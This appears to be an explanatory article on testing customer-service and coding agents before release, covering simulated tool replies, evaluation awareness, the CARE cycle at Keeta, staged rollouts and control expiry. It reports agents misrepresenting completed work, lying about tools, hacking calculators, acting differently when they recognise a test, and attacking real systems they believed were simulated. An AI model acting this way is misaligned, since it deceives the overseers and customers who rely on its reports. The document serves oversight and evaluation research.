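The method can also find new kinds of failure. An automated search of the simulated responses would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so, as with any clean set of runs, finding no severe failures doesn't rule out rarer ones.

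### Why tool use is the hardest case

Developers have the conversation that a chat response mainly depends on, but they can rarely rebuild all the state needed to reproduce a tool's replies. Each reply depends on the files and records as they were at that moment, and a long coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead could cause the harm developers want to predict.

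Williams and colleagues tested a compromise on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. One language model, GPT-5.5, continued each task, and another, GPT-5.4, invented the tools' replies. The second model had four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including any temporary errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where harmless commands could really run;
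- a searchable collection of calls and replies from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This result matters more than how real the continuations look, because realistic continuations can still produce the wrong number of failures. The figures for GPT-5.5 were forecasts, so they don't confirm that the method works for a new model. The researchers also included only tasks for which they had the complete code, and these tasks may be easier to simulate than others.

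A service desk can use the same aids. The mock software holds the records, so the model only has to generate replies for services that nobody has built. Read-only access is riskier because even a search can send customer data to another firm.

### Borrowing public conversations

A company that has never run a service desk agent has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could replace private ones, using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last response in 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

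These averages combine kinds of misbehaviour with very different errors. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six kinds that they associate with agents' work, including misrepresenting what work is complete, promising to continue in the background and lying about tools. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. An agent's false claim to have issued a refund belongs in this group, so public chats are a poor basis for forecasting failures at a service desk.

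Outside testers also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When the agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 using constructed tests, replayed conversations and live conversations.

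| Measure | Constructed tests | Replay | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model reads the run and calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The agent's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.018% |
| The agent reasons about how others oversee it | 0.84–76% | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.12% |

The first measure shows how recognisable a run is, not whether the agent noticed. The constructed tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain real users' messages, so it makes sense that they look real. None of the constructed tests was a simulated company, so the rates for simulated companies could be quite different.

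If an agent recognises a share $a$ of its cases as tests, and fails at rate $f_1$ when it does and $f_0$ when it doesn't, the simulated failure rate is

$$f_{\text{sim}}=a f_1+(1-a)f_0 .$$

Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% when it recognises one, which it does in 60% of simulated runs. Developers will see failures in 5.2% of those runs, about half the live rate of 10%. A control that prevents half of all failures will seem to cut the failure rate by 2.6 percentage points instead of five, and developers might reject it as not worth the trouble.

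A simulation can also make an agent look worse than it would be in live use. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude models attacked real systems that they believed were part of a simulation. Similarly, an agent that believes a customer is invented might approve a refund that it would refuse to a real customer.

To measure how suspecting a test affects an agent, developers can run each case in two versions, one with an obvious clue that it is a test and one without, and compare the failure rates. This is better than comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the agent may not mention its suspicion, and suspicious cases may be harder for other reasons. An invented email address is one possible clue. Domain endings reserved for testing are safe, but an agent may recognise them. Ordinary-looking domains that the company owns avoid that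 problem, as long as the environment stays closed.

### CARE at Keeta

OpenAI's study concerns single responses from a general assistant. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete cycle for a customer service agent at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery platform. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, CARE-31B. Complete replacement cuts the serving cost per service order by 70.5%.

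A program compiles the simulation from the current customer-service policy. It looks for points where a fact changes the correct decision and writes a case for each. In one example, a customer reports a missing order that the system lists as delivered. The simulated customer can dispute the delivery only after learning that status from the agent or the screen, so an agent that never looks up the order won't reach the dispute. The simulation also has a movable clock, so a refund review can finish during a case. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and leave the records in the required state. When the policy changes, the program compiles a new test, which stays fixed while the developers compare candidates.

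An outside language model then inspects the conversations. One step ranks them by suspicion, a second analyses the most suspicious along with some borderline and seemingly harmless ones, and an independent reviewer tries to refute the result. The name of the model that produced the conversation is hidden at every step. Only confirmed failures count as bad cases, so the published rate is probably too low.

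The inspection runs all day on live conversations to find failures the model can learn from. It also checks conversations from the simulation test to compare versions, and the published bad-case rates come from these simulated conversations. The drop from 6.42% to 1.97% therefore means that bad cases fell from about 36 to 11 out of 559 simulated conversations. Keeta's customers may have encountered a different rate.

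| Version | Simulation accuracy | Confirmed bad cases in simulation | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | +1.73 |

Live satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars. GPT-5.4 served other customers during the same period, so any holiday or change to the shared harness affected both models.

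From V0 to V5, simulation accuracy rose by only about six cases in 559, which could be chance. The number of bad cases fell by much more. Jiang and colleagues chose V5 from four training variants using the same 559 cases, so the cases weren't a completely independent test. But the variants had 10, 16, 14 and 11 bad cases, so choosing among them can explain only a small part of the fall.

The live results didn't always match the simulated ones. V1 improved on both simulated measures, but its live satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. Ratings were scarce in the early periods, so the gap may not truly have grown. After V1, satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 rose with every version. V4 and V5 had small leads that could easily be chance ($p=0.85$ and $p=0.47$), though a modest difference in either direction is also possible.

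For a new version to go forward, its combined score has to be at least as high as that of the deployed one. With $A$ for simulation accuracy and $B$ for the bad-case rate, both in percent, the score is

$$S=\tfrac12\,[A+(100-B)] .$$

V5 passed because it had fewer bad cases than V4, although its accuracy was about a point lower. Considering accuracy and bad cases together helps guard against some forms of false success. For example, a model trained by another method had a bad-case rate of only 1.88% because it handed conversations to staff immediately, but it passed just 15.1% of the cases. However, a service desk should keep forbidden actions out of such an average.

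After the score come a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and approval by a person. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

CARE mainly updates the model. An attribution step sends faults in the harness, the tools or the written policy to the people who repair them, and only the model's own errors are used for training. For each of these errors, a program cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and an outside model proposes a correction. The model then learns from a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction. The results therefore support the cycle of inspection, attribution and comparison, but don't measure the benefit of control logic. Jiang and colleagues also haven't measured how closely their simulation matches live conversations or how often the attribution is right.

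### Releasing the agent in four stages

In a live comparison, the agent serves real customers from the first day, but a service desk can run two safer stages first. The limits in this plan are illustrative and set for an agent with a forecast failure rate of 2.9%.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Read live tickets and record what it would do | 16 or more wrong proposals in 300 tickets, or one that would have sent records to the wrong person |
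| Limited permissions | Make changes that staff can undo, and request approval for the rest | Staff undo more than 5% of its changes, or miss a deliberately wrong request |
| Partial traffic | Handle a random share of customers | Customers reopen clearly more tickets than in the comparison group, or the agent takes a forbidden action |
| Full use | Handle all tickets within its permissions | Failures in a weekly sample exceed the agreed limit, or somebody changes the model, a tool or the policy without rerunning the tests |

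The limit of 16 failures comes from the forecast. At a failure rate of 2.9%, 300 tickets produce about nine failures on average, and 16 or more only about 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 6%, the limit stops the agent about 72% of the time. The problem would go undetected the other 28% of the time, which is one reason to have further stages.

In the first stage, staff do the work and see the agent's proposals only afterwards, so that the proposals don't influence them. The agent can search the real records, but developers must block its first attempt to change anything. The run has no real replies after that point, so developers can either end the comparison there or continue with simulated replies, as OpenAI did. Either way, this stage can't show how customers react to the agent.

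In the second stage, the agent can make some changes without approval, such as to a ticket's category or priority, but it still needs approval to issue a refund or send an email. In the priority example, it also needs approval to save a ticket as priority 1, because that pages the engineer. Approvers should occasionally receive a deliberately wrong request, which the software won't carry out even if they approve it, to test whether they are still reading carefully.

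When the agent handles only part of the traffic, it is better to assign it customers than individual tickets, so that nobody deals with a different system each time they write. Comparing the two groups can take months. Suppose customers normally reopen 10% of tickets, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It needs about 3,800 tickets in each group. A desk that receives 10,000 tickets a month and gives the agent a tenth of them would need almost four months. The company can increase the agent's share sooner if it accepts that it will detect only larger differences. It needs no such calculation for forbidden actions, because a single one is enough reason to stop the rollout.

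Once the agent handles every customer, the company has no comparison group, so it may want toke​ep a few percent of customers with staff or the previous harness. It also has to keep the previous harness ready to run in case it needs to switch back. Mistakes made before the switch will remain, so somebody has to review what the agent did since the last check that found no problems.

### Turning live failures into new cases

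A failure on the live desk is useful in the simulation only if developers can reproduce it there. They first copy the relevant state from just before the agent's first wrong step and replace the real people and companies with invented ones. They must keep the links between records and any details that may have caused the failure, such as two customers with the same surname. Then they run the harness that failed. If it fails the same way at least some of the time, they can write the checker, the reference solution and a few deliberately wrong solutions, as for any other case.

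If an agent fails in live use but never in repeated simulated runs, the simulation probably lacks something that contributed to the failure. For example, the agent may have given up because the live search took 40 seconds, while the simulated search returned results immediately. The developers should then repair the simulation before anyone writes a control.

Policies change, so a refund that was correct in May may break the rules in June. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure by the policy that applied when it happened and keep that policy with the training example. They also limit repetition, typically keeping at most two examples of a situation in which customers repeatedly ask for a human, so that the most common complaint doesn't dominate the training.

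Their simulation test uses different cases from the failures that train the model. Developers of control logic need the same separation. Before anyone reads a new failure, they can assign it at random either to the author of the controls or to the held-out cases. Near-identical failures should go to the same group, because otherwise a control written for one failure would be tested on a near-copy of it.

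The ordinary set used for the forecast needs to be a new random sample of recent tickets, including those the agent handled well. None of the cases described above belongs in it.

### When a control expires

A control can stop being useful even if its code doesn't change. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, which turns EnterpriseOps-Gym and another benchmark into sequences in which the harness grows. The agent starts with the most frequently needed tools and gets rarer ones in stages. At each stage, it attempts the new tasks and repeats the old ones, whose tools are all still available.

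An agent based on GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks when it had only the tools each task needed, and 30.2% when it had all the tools released so far, though it used nearly three times as many tokens. But with more tools, it failed some tasks that it had solved with fewer. The size of this loss is unclear, because the paper gives it as 12.1% in one place and 5.3% in another. A company that checked only the overall pass rate would miss these failures.

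Changes made for an earlier set of tools can also hurt an agent's performance with new ones. On a smaller set of 63 tasks, Ke and colleagues tried two methods that automatically revise prompts or harness code. Both helped the agent keep its earlier abilities, but it did worse on tasks that needed newly added tools.

EvoHarnessBench only adds tools. It never changes or removes one, and it doesn't test individual controls, so it gives only indirect evidence about when a control expires. For the ticket-priority control, the likely causes are easy to list:

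| Change | Possible effect on the control | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The company adopts a new priority formula | It rejects correct priorities | The whole failure class, with new correct answers |
| The agent gets a tool for updating many tickets at once | The agent saves wrong priorities without triggering it | The forbidden change, through every tool that can make it |
| The ticket software begins to enforce the formula | It duplicates the software's own check | The same cases with the control switched off |
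| The provider replaces the model | The failure disappears, or the new model misreads the error message | The same cases with and without the control |

Each control needs a record of the tools, policy section and model it was tested with. If any of these changes, the control needs a new test. It also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away, to cover changes nobody noticed, such as an unannounced update by a software vendor.

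When a control expires, developers should review it and leave it on in the meantime, because switching it off automatically could let a forbidden action through. They can start by checking how many calls it has rejected. If it has rejected none, the agent may have stopped making the mistake or may be making it through another tool. Running the cases without the control shows which. For rare but serious failures, such as emailing records to the wrong company, a long period without rejections is a weak reason to remove a check that uses almost no resources. Deleting any control changes the harness, so the deletion has to pass the same tests as a new candidate.
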